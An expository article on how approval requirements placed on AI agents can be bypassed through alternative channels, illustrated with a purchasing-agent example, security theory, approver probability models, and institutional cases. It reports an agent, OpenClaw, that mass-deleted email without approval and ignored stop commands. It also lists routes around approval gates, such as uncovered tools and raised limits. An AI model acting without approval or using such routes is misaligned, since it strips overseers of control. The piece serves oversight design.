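# Whether human approval requirements on AI agents can be bypassed through alternative channels

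## What an approval requirement is and what it means to go around it

An approval requirement is a rule that someone may take a given action only after a designated person or body has agreed to it. Such rules are old and common. For example, a police officer needs a warrant to search a house, and a creditor needs a court order to take money from a debtor's bank account. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder gave both as cases in which the authority to act exists but its use depends on someone else's judgment, and asked how a computer system could work the same way.

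Companies now put the same kind of rule on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools to take actions such as changing files, sending messages and making payments. The model runs inside a harness, the software that passes its requested actions to the tools and can stop to ask a person first. How often the harness stops is configurable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes the level of autonomy as a harness parameter that operators can adjust for each task and each tool.

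An approval requirement can fail because the same result is available through an alternative channel, meaning a route on which nobody asks for the approver's consent. This can happen without anyone persuading, deceiving or even contacting her.

### The parts of an approval requirement

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle purchasing. The agent may pay bills on its own, but a finance officer must approve any payment above $10,000. A supplier sends a bill for $14,000.

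The agent is the requester and the finance officer is the approver. The approval gate is the procedure meant to stop the payment until she agrees. The harness holds the payment and shows her the supplier's name and the amount. The thing acted on is the money in the company's account. The enforcement point is the place where the payment either goes through or does not, and it may not be where the gate is. If the company's bank carries out any transfer order that arrives with the right password, the enforcement point is at the bank, which checks the password but not whether the officer consented.

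Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate in agent software that first applies rules forbidding some actions outright, then rules letting low-risk actions pass, and sends whatever remains to a person. In the purchasing example, the gate rejects a transfer to a blocked account, allows $300 for printer paper, and sends the $14,000 bill to the officer. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The $10,000 threshold is a crude measure of damage and doesn't account for reversibility, so a refundable deposit of $12,000 needs consent while an irreversible payment of $9,000 does not.

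Saltzer and Schroeder gave an older picture of the same arrangement, in which someone builds an impenetrable wall around the thing to protect, makes a door in it, and posts a guard at the door. Whether anyone can go around the guard depends on the wall, but it is easy to put all the effort into who the guard is, what appears on her screen, and how quickly she answers.

### Overruled, inattentive, or never asked

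The $14,000 can leave the account against the purpose of the rule in three ways. In the first, the officer refuses the request and the finance director, who has the right to review her decisions, overrules her. The officer has still received and judged the request, and the record can show who refused it and who reversed the refusal. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the rule, which may well allow appeals.

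The approver may also agree without judging the request. Huang and Zhou use the term "approval fatigue" for users clicking approve by reflex because they get too many prompts. The approval step has then run without obtaining the judgment it was meant to obtain. Even an attentive approver may have too little information to judge. Huang (2026), in the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that a record might contain forty-seven consents to single operations and show nothing about their combined outcome.

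The payment may also never reach her for approval. This is the only failure that alternative channels cause. Inattentive approval can lead to it indirectly, because people who have stopped reading the prompts have little reason to keep them, and if they switch them off, the agent acts without anyone's approval.

Overruling the officer and going around her are harder to tell apart than they seem. Suppose that after she refuses, the bill goes to a department head whom the rule does not mention, and he releases the money. Nobody has reviewed her decision, and the payment has gone out with the approval of someone whose consent the rule does not require.

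### Four kinds of alternative channel

In the purchasing example the alternative channels look like this:

- Another authority: a department head who can also release payments approves the bill in place of the finance officer.
- An exception: someone marks the bill as urgent, and the company's emergency rule lets urgent bills go out before the officer has looked at them.
- Another tool or credential (a credential is a password, token or role that a computer service accepts as proof of authority): the agent can also use a company card, and the gate covers only bank transfers.
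- A changed setting: an administrator raises the limit to $20,000, and the bill no longer needs consent.

None of these has to involve bad faith, since the emergency rule is meant to be used and companies raise limits for sound reasons. But in each case the officer no longer exercises judgment.

The push to go around an approval requirement can come from a person, the organisation or the agent. A manager may want the payment made because their project is waiting for parts. The organisation as a whole may want it made if production stops while the officer is on holiday. The agent may pursue it because paying the supplier is a step in its task. The organisation can rewrite its own rule, the manager may have enough rank to get the payment made another way, and the agent has whatever tools and credentials somebody connected to it. In every case, the party going around the approver is probably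 an insider. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

Changes to settings can undo any check. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of working out whether a man named O'Hara could get access to a certain file. Besides checking whether he has access now, one must check whether he may change the list of people with access, whether he may change the list of people who may change that list, and so on upwards. In an organisation the chain ends with an administrator at the top, and Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing checks how that person uses the power.

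Their remedy, which they called a prescript, is an early form of approval requirement: a rule attached to an access list that applies when an authorised person tries to change the list. The computer might only log the change, or it might delay it for a day. It might also hold the change until a second person attempts the same one, or until a particular person sends a signal, which they compared to a court order. They thought prescripts were essential to any system meant to model real authority, but poorly developed in the computers of their day. In the purchasing example, a prescript on the $10,000 limit would mean that raising the limit needed someone's consent, just as the payment did.

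### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic account of what a check needs so that nobody can get around it. It is the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders away was no longer enough, because an attacker might have a proper account and the right to run programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by any program to use another program, data or a device with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson presents the list as a table with users and programs as rows, the things they might use as columns, and permissions in the cells.

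He sets three conditions for the mechanism that does the comparing. It "must be tamper proof", it "must always be invoked", and it must be small enough that somebody can assure its analysis and tests are complete. If people can tamper with the mechanism, its verdicts can't be trusted. If nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system, even if it runs well.

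Anderson adds that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Suppose the company's payroll program can send any sum without going through the gate. By this reasoning, the payroll program is part of the approval mechanism, and whoever is responsible for the $10,000 rule has to protect and examine it too.

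Anderson applied the conditions to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for basic functions such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement turned off, so the check did not always run. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

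Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement that a check never be skipped its usual name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They required the check to apply during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and the system to have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. In the purchasing example, an "always allow this supplier" button stores such a result. If the company later lowers the limit or takes the officer off the job, the stored approval has to lapse, or payments will continue without valid authority.

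Anderson means this more strictly than Saltzer and Schroeder do, holding that a mechanism that misses any one condition "cannot be considered secure". Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and treated a violation as a symptom that calls for careful review. The milder reading is more useful for approval requirements in ordinary organisations, because hardly any of these requirements would pass Anderson's test and the aim is to find where the gaps are.

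Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a reference monitor suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and then either blocks the call or lets it take effect. But showing that such a monitor always runs is hard. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a check built into the core of an operating system. In the paper's first version, the author claimed that all of 123 paths went through the check. The author withdrew this claim after a recount found that 43 of the 59 paths by which an agent could reach the system went through it.

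Even a perfect reference monitor leaves two gaps. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, so a flawless monitor would still release the $14,000 to anyone who had the finance officer's password. The rules may also be incomplete. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. A supplier who bills $9,000 every month receives $108,000 in a year without the officer's consent, even though every check works correctly.

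### A written rule, a prompt and a lock

One way for the company to apply its $10,000 rule is to write it into the staff handbook or the agent's instructions. Nothing then stops a payment if the reader ignores the rule. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, judge that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of Anderson's conditions. Huang's essay describes a researcher at Meta who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. This approval requirement existed only as an instruction, and when the agent's memory system dropped it, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A written rule can still influence people, who face penalties for breaking it. Saltzer and Schroeder mention the "Top Secret" stamp on a military document, which is only a notice, though ignoring it can bring serious penalties.

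A prompt on a screen holds a payment for approval, provided the payment goes through the program that shows the prompt. *Kairos* (2026) describes this limitation for agents, noting that a check placed where the harness dispatches tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares. Whether the prompt is tamper-proof depends on who can change the harness's settings. The prompt's code may be short enough to verify, but verifying it does not rule out a bypass if the other routes to the bank account are unknown.

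A physical lock does best on all three counts. It is simple enough to inspect, altering it takes effort and tools, and it holds against everyone who tries the door. It can also require two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes or the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. But a lock protects only as well as what surrounds it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet: a thief can easily get the papers, but he wrecks the cabinet and the next user notices. Software break-ins often leave no such sign, because a skilled intruder can repair both the damage and the records of it. In the purchasing example, the closest equivalent to a lock would be for the bank to refuse any transfer above $10,000 without the officer's own signature. That would close every route through the account, whatever program sent the order, but the company card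 would remain a way around it.

### Approval and supervision

Requiring approval before an action differs from supervising with the power to intervene, although people often call both "human oversight". Zhou and colleagues distinguish three arrangements in agent software. In the first, the harness pauses before every potentially consequential action and waits for approval. In the second, it lets the agent act and shows a person the results afterwards. In the third, it lets the agent run and halts only when it detects a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation. The $10,000 limit is a simple trigger of the third kind, because only payments above it wait for approval.

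An approval requirement blocks an action when nobody responds. If the finance officer is asleep, the payment waits. If she were only watching a list of outgoing payments with a stop button beside it, the payment would go through. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for making refusal the default, partly because a check that wrongly refuses soon brings a complaint, while one that wrongly permits may go unnoticed for a long time.

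Supervision also depends on the intervention arriving in time and having an effect. When OpenClaw began deleting the researcher's email, she repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut down the process by hand. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, for this reason intercepts an operation before the operating system carries it out, so that a denied operation never takes effect, whereas a monitor can only react to events that have already happened. Approval takes time, so a supplier who needs the money today may not get it. That delay gives the manager, the company or the agent a reason to look for another way to pay.

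## How the number of approvers and routes changes what gets through

Suppose the finance officer wrongly approves one in ten of the harmful bills that reach her, such as duplicates or frauds. Her error rate, q, is therefore 0.1. The company then gives four colleagues the same power to approve large bills, so that nobody has to wait while she is on holiday. Each colleague has the same error rate as she does, but the share of harmful bills that the company pays can still rise or fall a great deal, depending on how the approval rule combines their decisions.

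### Any one, all, or a quorum

If one acceptance is enough, a harmful bill fails only when every approver refuses it. If each of n approvers independently accepts it with probability q, they all refuse with probability (1 − q)^n, and the bill goes through with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With five approvers and q = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. This assumes the requester keeps asking until someone accepts or every approver has refused.

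If all n must accept, the bill goes through only when all of them err, with probability q^n. For two approvers that is 1%.

A quorum, a requirement that at least k of n approvers agree, lies between these. Its formula adds up the chances that exactly k approvers err, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i approvers out of n. For two of three, there are three ways to pick the two who err, so the chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.7%. The chance that all three err adds 0.1%, so the total is 2.8%.

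The same formulas apply to sound bills if we replace q with each approver's probability of accepting a sound bill. Suppose this probability is 0.9.

| Rule | Harmful bills paid | Sound bills paid |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 41% | nearly 100% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |

Requiring both of two approvers stops almost all the harm, but it also blocks about one sound bill in five. Requiring two of three stops more harm than a single approver and blocks fewer sound bills. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) states that enough fallible decision makers, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly as long as they do better than chance. The only obstacle is the extra work, which in the purchasing example means three or five people reading every large bill.

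### A route with no approver on it

Suppose a requester can also find and use an alternative channel, such as the company card that the gate does not cover, with probability u. The company then stops a harmful bill only if the approver refuses it and the requester does not use the other channel, so harm passes with probability 1 − (1 − q)(1 − u).

With q = 0.1 and u = 0.2, that is 28%. If the company trains the officer until she misses only one harmful bill in a hundred, the total falls to 20.8%. A second mandatory approver has the same effect, because q² is also 0.01. Halving u without training the officer gives 19%, which is lower than the 20% that would remain even if she never missed a harmful bill.

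Closing routes is not always the better choice, though. At these values, cutting u by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.9 points, and the same cut in q lowers it by 0.8. u can fall further only because it is larger. But u is much harder to measure. The company can estimate q by sending the officer test bills, while estimating u requires a list of routes that the company may not know it has. Routes that are each unlikely to be found can also add up. If a requester has a 5% chance of finding each of four routes, u is about 18.5%.

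The two numbers can also affect each other. Suppose the stricter regime that lowers q to 0.01 also delays so many sound bills that people start looking for ways around it, and u rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Harm then passes 30.7% of the time, which is more often than before the stricter regime.

### Shared mistakes and chosen approvers

Real approvers don't err independently. They read the same form, attend the same training and trust the same supplier database, so a forgery that fools one is likely to fool the next. In a simple model, the approvers give one common answer, right or wrong, in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. This overlap makes a lax rule somewhat safer. If approval from any one of five is enough, 25.5% of harmful bills pass instead of 41%, because asking again often brings the same refusal. But the overlap also makes strict rules less effective. Requiring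 both of two approvers lets through 5.5% instead of 1%, and requiring two of three lets through 6.4% instead of 2.8%. No quorum in this model, however large, gets below 5%, because the common answer is wrong in 10% of the cases where there is one.

Letting the requester choose whom to ask has the opposite effect under a lax rule, where any one approval is enough. Suppose four of the five approvers miss 5% of harmful bills and the fifth misses 30%. Their average is still 10%, and a harmful bill sent to one of them at random passes with that probability. A requester who knows the office goes to the fifth approver first and has a 30% chance of success. If he then tries the other four, his chance rises to 43%. If one refusal bound all five approvers, his chance would stay at 30%, because he could still choose whom to ask first. The approvers' average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to what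 gets through when the requester can choose the most lenient one.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising an economy in which fallible decision makers accept or reject projects. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can start a project on its own. A project reaches one firm at random and, if that firm rejects it, goes to the other. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau screens every project and passes those it accepts to a higher bureau, which makes the final choice. If each screen accepts a given project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². These are the any-one and all-must-agree rules for n = 2.

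The difference between the two is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. Which arrangement earns more depends only on the projects that would get a mixed review, with one screen for and one against. A polyarchy accepts these and a hierarchy drops them. Let a be the share of good projects, z₁ the gain from a good one, z₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ their chances of passing a single screen. The polyarchy does better when

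a · z₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) · z₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

In the purchasing example, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 on both sides and cancels. If one in ten large bills is harmful, requiring two signatures is worthwhile only when the average harmful payment costs the company more than nine times what the average sound payment is worth to it. That is plausible for an irreversible transfer to a fraudster, but much less so for a duplicate invoice that the supplier will refund.

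When Sah and Stiglitz let each screen choose how strict to be, instead of fixing its error rates, they found that the firms in a polyarchy set a higher bar than the bureaus in a hierarchy. A firm knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts, and that another firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. In one case that they solved in full, this caution was enough to make the polyarchy more profitable whenever fewer than half of the available projects were good, which reverses the tendency under fixed error rates. The effect may not carry over to an organisation with several approvers, because the model's firms keep the profits and bear the losses on whatever they accept. A department head who releases money from somebody else's budget has less reason to be strict, and he may not know that the finance officer has already refused the bill.

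In the basic model, the second firm cannot tell a new project from one that another firm has rejected. If firms label the projects they reject, the second firm can apply a stricter test to those, though somebody has to pay for the labelling. Letting any one unit veto a project selects the same projects as requiring every unit to accept it. But Sah and Stiglitz point out that the veto rule works only if each unit tells the others what it has rejected, while firms that can each accept projects on their own don't need to tell each other anything. For approval requirements, this means that a refusal stops a request only if everyone else who could approve it learns of the refusal.

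### The unilateralist's curse

The 41% could arise even if no requester acts in bad faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model N agents who can each take a step that affects everyone, and who each want to take it only if it serves the common good. The step has a true value V, which no agent knows. Each agent sees V plus a random error and acts if the sum is positive. When V is negative, each agent has some probability p of misjudging it as positive, and the probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

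If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The average of their estimates may be very accurate, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

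The reverse of the unilateralist's curse occurs when every agent must agree. The most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome, so good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes may be examples, although others plainly reflect national interests.

They propose three remedies. One is for the agents to share their information and reasoning before anyone decides, but this takes time, and people often still disagree even with the same facts. Another is for each agent to correct her own estimate by asking what the step is probably worth if she is the only one in favour. In an example where initiatives are worth zero on average, an agent who knows of one other agent should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 if she knows of three others. The five approvers could do the same without meeting, by each treating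 a large bill as one that the other four may have turned down.

The last remedy is for each person to defer to the group or to one member of it, whatever they privately think. Even an arbitrary norm, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias that comes from having several people who can each act alone, though not the tallest person's own mistakes. A designated approver works the same way and need not be wiser than her colleagues, because much of the benefit comes from having only one approver. A majority vote does better still in the paper's calculations, provided that the voters' biases are at least partly independent. But the vote has to bind everyone who can act. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each carry out a climate project. Four agree to follow a vote, while the fifth plans to go ahead regardless. The fifth nation is an unchecked route that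 the other four cannot close by voting carefully.

The authors raise the main objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the US war in Vietnam. Most of his peers with the same clearance presumably thought nobody should leak them, and if he had deferred to those peers, the public would not have learned what the papers contained. The authors concede that universal deference might not have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount.

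*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, takes the concession further. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back, so a general principle of deference would only restrain them more, and that anyone who wants to stop a particular action should argue from the harms of that action. Two replies bear on the formulas. One commenter notes that if most people take their view from the same authority, their majority counts for little more than one opinion. Another doubts that the model fits cases in which the agents want different things. Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was hardly an independent judgment of the common good.

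Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the curse deserves most attention where no later protection exists: with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. For example, a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should probably pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the danger. If any of five people can start something but a separate approver must clear it later, and each person has a 10% error rate, only 4.1% of harmful cases get through both steps, compared with about 90% of good ones. By that reasoning, letting any one of five people approve a payment is a serious problem if the transfer can't be reversed, but only a modest one if an auditor will examine the bill before the money leaves.

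### Review boards for medical research

In the United States, clinical trials of experimental drugs and devices cannot begin until an institutional review board has approved the plan. A board has at least five members and weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits. Some boards belong to the university or hospital doing the research, while others are independent companies that a sponsor can choose among.

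In 1998 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services reported a few cases in which sponsors or researchers, unhappy with one board's review, had moved to another board without telling it about the first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with a notice, *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), asking for comments on whether applicants should have to disclose earlier reviews. In the model, this requirement would correspond to labeling the rejects. Neither the FDA nor the Inspector General proposed forbidding a second application; the Inspector General objected only that the second board did not know about the first review.

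The notice listed several difficulties. An applicant might have to disclose every earlier decision or only unfavourable ones, and "unfavourable" could mean anything from a refusal to a request for changes. The FDA might never learn of a breach, since applicants would report to the boards and not to the agency. And a board that knew of an earlier decision might follow it even if it was a poor one, especially if it came from a well-known institution.

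A rough calculation suggests how much that last worry matters. Suppose two boards each wrongly accept 10% of harmful studies, and either can approve. Without disclosure, 19% of harmful studies get through. If learning of a refusal halves the second board's acceptance rate for harmful studies to 5%, 14.5% get through. If it also lowers that board's acceptance rate for sound studies from 90% to 70%, the share of sound studies eventually approved falls only from 99% to 97%. These assumed effects are guesses, but deference would have to be much stronger before disclosure did more harm than good, unless harmful studies are rare or losing a sound study is very harmful.

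The FDA dropped the idea four years later. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), it said it had received 55 comments. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of "IRB shopping" and did not think it a significant problem. Many feared extra work and delay, especially in studies with many sites. The federal office that protects research participants also saw no reason to believe that the practice happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify a rule "at this time". This is weak evidence that the practice was rare. The complaint was that second boards did not know about first reviews, so we would expect them to lack first-hand knowledge even if shopping were common.

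Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, tested how far boards could differ on one application. The test, described in *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), ran from January 2008 to March 2009. GAO invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk". Investigators picked three independent boards whose initial paperwork was less burdensome and sent them the same study plan, which was vague in places and gave false credentials for the lead researcher.

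One board unanimously approved the study after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the agency's public database would have cast doubt on it. The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The third asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and for the timing and locations of the tests. GAO's staff could not answer in that detail and withdrew both applications. A member of the third board later told them that the plan was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

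Under the rule in force, one approval out of three was enough. If the law had required two, the study would have been rejected. But q can't be estimated from three boards that weren't chosen at random, and GAO did not apply to one board after being turned down by another, so the test shows how much boards can differ but not how often sponsors exploit the difference. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's false CV or medical licence, so a quorum would not have caught that error.

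GAO also invented a review board and registered it online, and the health department listed it in its directory. The department then approved an application in which GAO's fictitious company named the fictitious board as its reviewer. A real company asked the board to add a clinic to ongoing trials involving invasive surgery. GAO declined and destroyed the papers, but Kutz notes that the board could have authorised the work, and could have approved GAO's own fictitious study. An applicant who can set up the approver doesn't need to search for a lenient one, so q becomes 1 in the formula regardless of the quality of the other boards.

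Department officials replied that they did not check whether the information in registrations and applications was true. Three employees handled about 300 of each every month. The officials said that further evaluation would not be worthwhile even with more resources, because anyone who gave false information would probably be caught when applying for federal money. That reasoning does not apply to privately funded research, and a company can benefit from the department's approval without seeking federal money. Representatives of one of the boards that turned the study down told GAO that the company's federal approval number had made it look credible.

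ProPublica, in *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, identified Coast IRB of Colorado as the board that had approved the study. Coast said it had been mistaken to trust its members' professional credentials to protect the system. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Coast announced in April that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies.

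The FDA (2022) later proposed that all US sites in a joint study rely on one review board, with some exceptions, mainly to reduce paperwork and delay. A sponsor could then no longer collect approvals at some sites while boards at others refused. But if the sponsor may choose the board, the most lenient one available would decide for every site.

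## Going to a different authority after a refusal

Sponsors of medical trials could choose among boards of equal standing. More often, an organisation names a single approver, and someone who wants to act despite her refusal has to change who decides. He may be able to replace her or get someone else to sign. He may also tell colleagues that another body has dealt with the matter, so that nobody thinks to ask her. A customer whose supplier refuses can take the order to another supplier.

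### Replacing the approver: the dismissal of Archibald Cox

In May 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate break-in, the 1972 presidential election and allegations against President Nixon and his staff. Under a Justice Department regulation, Cox could decide whether to contest the president's claims of executive privilege, the right to keep White House communications from the courts and Congress, and could lose his job only for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon therefore needed Cox's agreement to get a demand dropped. He also could not dismiss Cox at will and needed the attorney general to do it.

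That October Cox insisted that the White House comply with a court order that was no longer open to review. Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The duties of attorney general then passed to Robert Bork, the solicitor general, who dismissed Cox on 20 October in a two-sentence letter. Three days later Bork cancelled the regulation and backdated the cancellation to 21 October.

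Nixon's power over Cox was indirect. He could remove anyone who refused to dismiss the prosecutor, and the next person in the line of succession would take over at once. The power to dismiss Cox went with the office, so two officeholders' refusals did not protect him once a third was willing. Such a line of succession works like a rule that requires approval from only one of several people, except that here each approver who refused also lost his post.

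Some members of Congress sued, and a federal judge, Gesell (1973), held in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal. He reasoned that without the regulation, the attorney general could have dismissed Cox at any time and for any reason. But the attorney general had chosen to limit his own power, and a regulation binds the department that issues it while it is in force. Bork admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety, but argued that cancelling the regulation had lawfully ended the job. Gesell rejected this argument because the regulation said that the prosecutor would serve until he had finished or until he and the attorney general agreed on a date, so nobody could abolish the office without the prosecutor's consent. The department had also brought back an almost identical regulation less than three weeks after cancelling the first, and Gesell called the manoeuvre a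 "ruse" for getting rid of Cox.

Cox did not get his job back. He had not joined the lawsuit and was returning to Harvard, and a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had been sworn in on 5 November. Gesell did not want to disturb Jaworski's investigation, so the court declared the replacement unlawful but left it in place. This is roughly the result to expect when a court reviews a dismissal weeks later.

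Publicity seems to have limited Nixon more. The public knew that two officials had refused, members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach him, and the investigation continued under a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The new regulation also protected Jaworski better than the old one had protected Cox. Even for an extraordinary impropriety, he could be removed only if the president determined that certain congressional leaders had reached a "consensus" in favour of it. Replacing the approver therefore required approval too, much like the prescripts that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted for changes to an access list. The obvious weakness was that the president would decide whether there was a consensus.

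The prosecutor's protection also came only from a regulation. Richardson had given the Senate detailed promises about the prosecutor's independence before it confirmed him, but Gesell found that those promises had no legal effect. He wrote that Congress could pass a law if it wanted stronger protection.

### Finding another signature: the 2004 surveillance renewal

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush signed a secret order for intelligence collection that included wiretapping without warrants. The President's Surveillance Program needed repeated renewal, and Attorney General John Ashcroft certified its legality for two and a half years, until his department stopped doing so in March 2004. His deputy, James Comey, refused to sign off on the next renewal and held to his refusal in a confrontation with the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, in Ashcroft's hospital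 room, as Benson and Frieden (2009) reported for CNN. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reports that Bush then signed a new authorisation, and that Gonzales certified its legality instead. Both reports drew on a 2009 review by five inspectors general.

Bush signed the authorisation himself, and the certificate was only a statement that it was legal. The Justice Department's refusal could therefore hold up the programme only as long as Bush insisted that the department provide the certificate, so nobody had to remove Comey to get around the refusal.

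The certificate had been worth something because it came from outside the White House. When the president's own counsel signs for his programme, the signature no longer adds a second judgment, or at least not one that anybody else has reason to rely on. This is a difficulty for the defence that the president was simply overruling a subordinate, which holds that he is responsible for the whole executive branch, that the Justice Department advises him, and that he may prefer another lawyer's advice.

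The earlier certificates were also weak. WBUR (2009) reported that until March 2004 Ashcroft did not know the exact nature of some of the activities he had been approving. Only Ashcroft, one other person in the department and John Yoo, the official who wrote the legal memos, knew about the programme in its early years. This secrecy limited the number of people who could have objected and left Ashcroft dependent on what a subordinate told him. The approval rule was therefore probably least effective in those years, although it appeared to be working.

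The administration renewed the programme despite Comey's refusal, but made changes to it after officials threatened to resign. Threatening to resign gives a refusal some force that withholding a signature alone does not. If several senior lawyers had left at once, Congress and the press would have known that something was wrong, even if none of the lawyers could say what it was.

Officials and congressional leaders later disputed whether Congress had agreed. Gonzales testified in July 2007 that the "consensus" of congressional leaders had been to continue the programme. According to a statement from Nancy Pelosi's office, she, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle contradicted him, saying they had told Vice President Dick Cheney at a meeting in March 2004 that there was no consensus. Michael Hayden, who had directed the National Security Agency, maintained that no member of Congress had urged that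 the programme be stopped. Gonzales's claim conflicts with the leaders' account, but Hayden's does not, because a leader can withhold agreement without asking for a programme to stop. Since a briefing doesn't require a vote, an official can later report an agreement that the people he briefed say they never gave.

### Claiming clearance: OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. It came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a video deposition shown to the jury on 6 May, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a report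 by The Verge that TechYes (2026) reposted. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. The fact-checking site Lenz quotes Reuters to the same effect.

In Murati's account, Altman claimed an exemption from review rather than an approval. This is an effective way around an approver. If colleagues believe the lawyers have ruled the review unnecessary, nobody submits the model, and the board never gets the chance to refuse it. The claim also requires no formal power over the board. A chief executive's word is usually enough, as long as colleagues don't check with the lawyers. Murati did check, and she found the discrepancy in one conversation.

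Her testimony was under oath, but it is one person's account of what two other people said, and the mismatch alone could have come from a misunderstanding. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers answered the broader attack on its safety record by questioning another witness. She conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company, but that comparison is irrelevant to what the legal department told Altman.

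Two older complaints concern GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than the deposition. TechCrunch also reports the Indian deployment, as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

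The Indian test differs from the other two complaints because the problem was access to the model. Microsoft could run GPT-4 whether or not the committee had agreed. Better reporting would have told the directors about the test sooner, but it would not have prevented it. For the disputed enhancements, however, it might have been enough for the directors to get the committee's decisions directly from the committee.

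### Changing the supplier: the Pentagon and Anthropic

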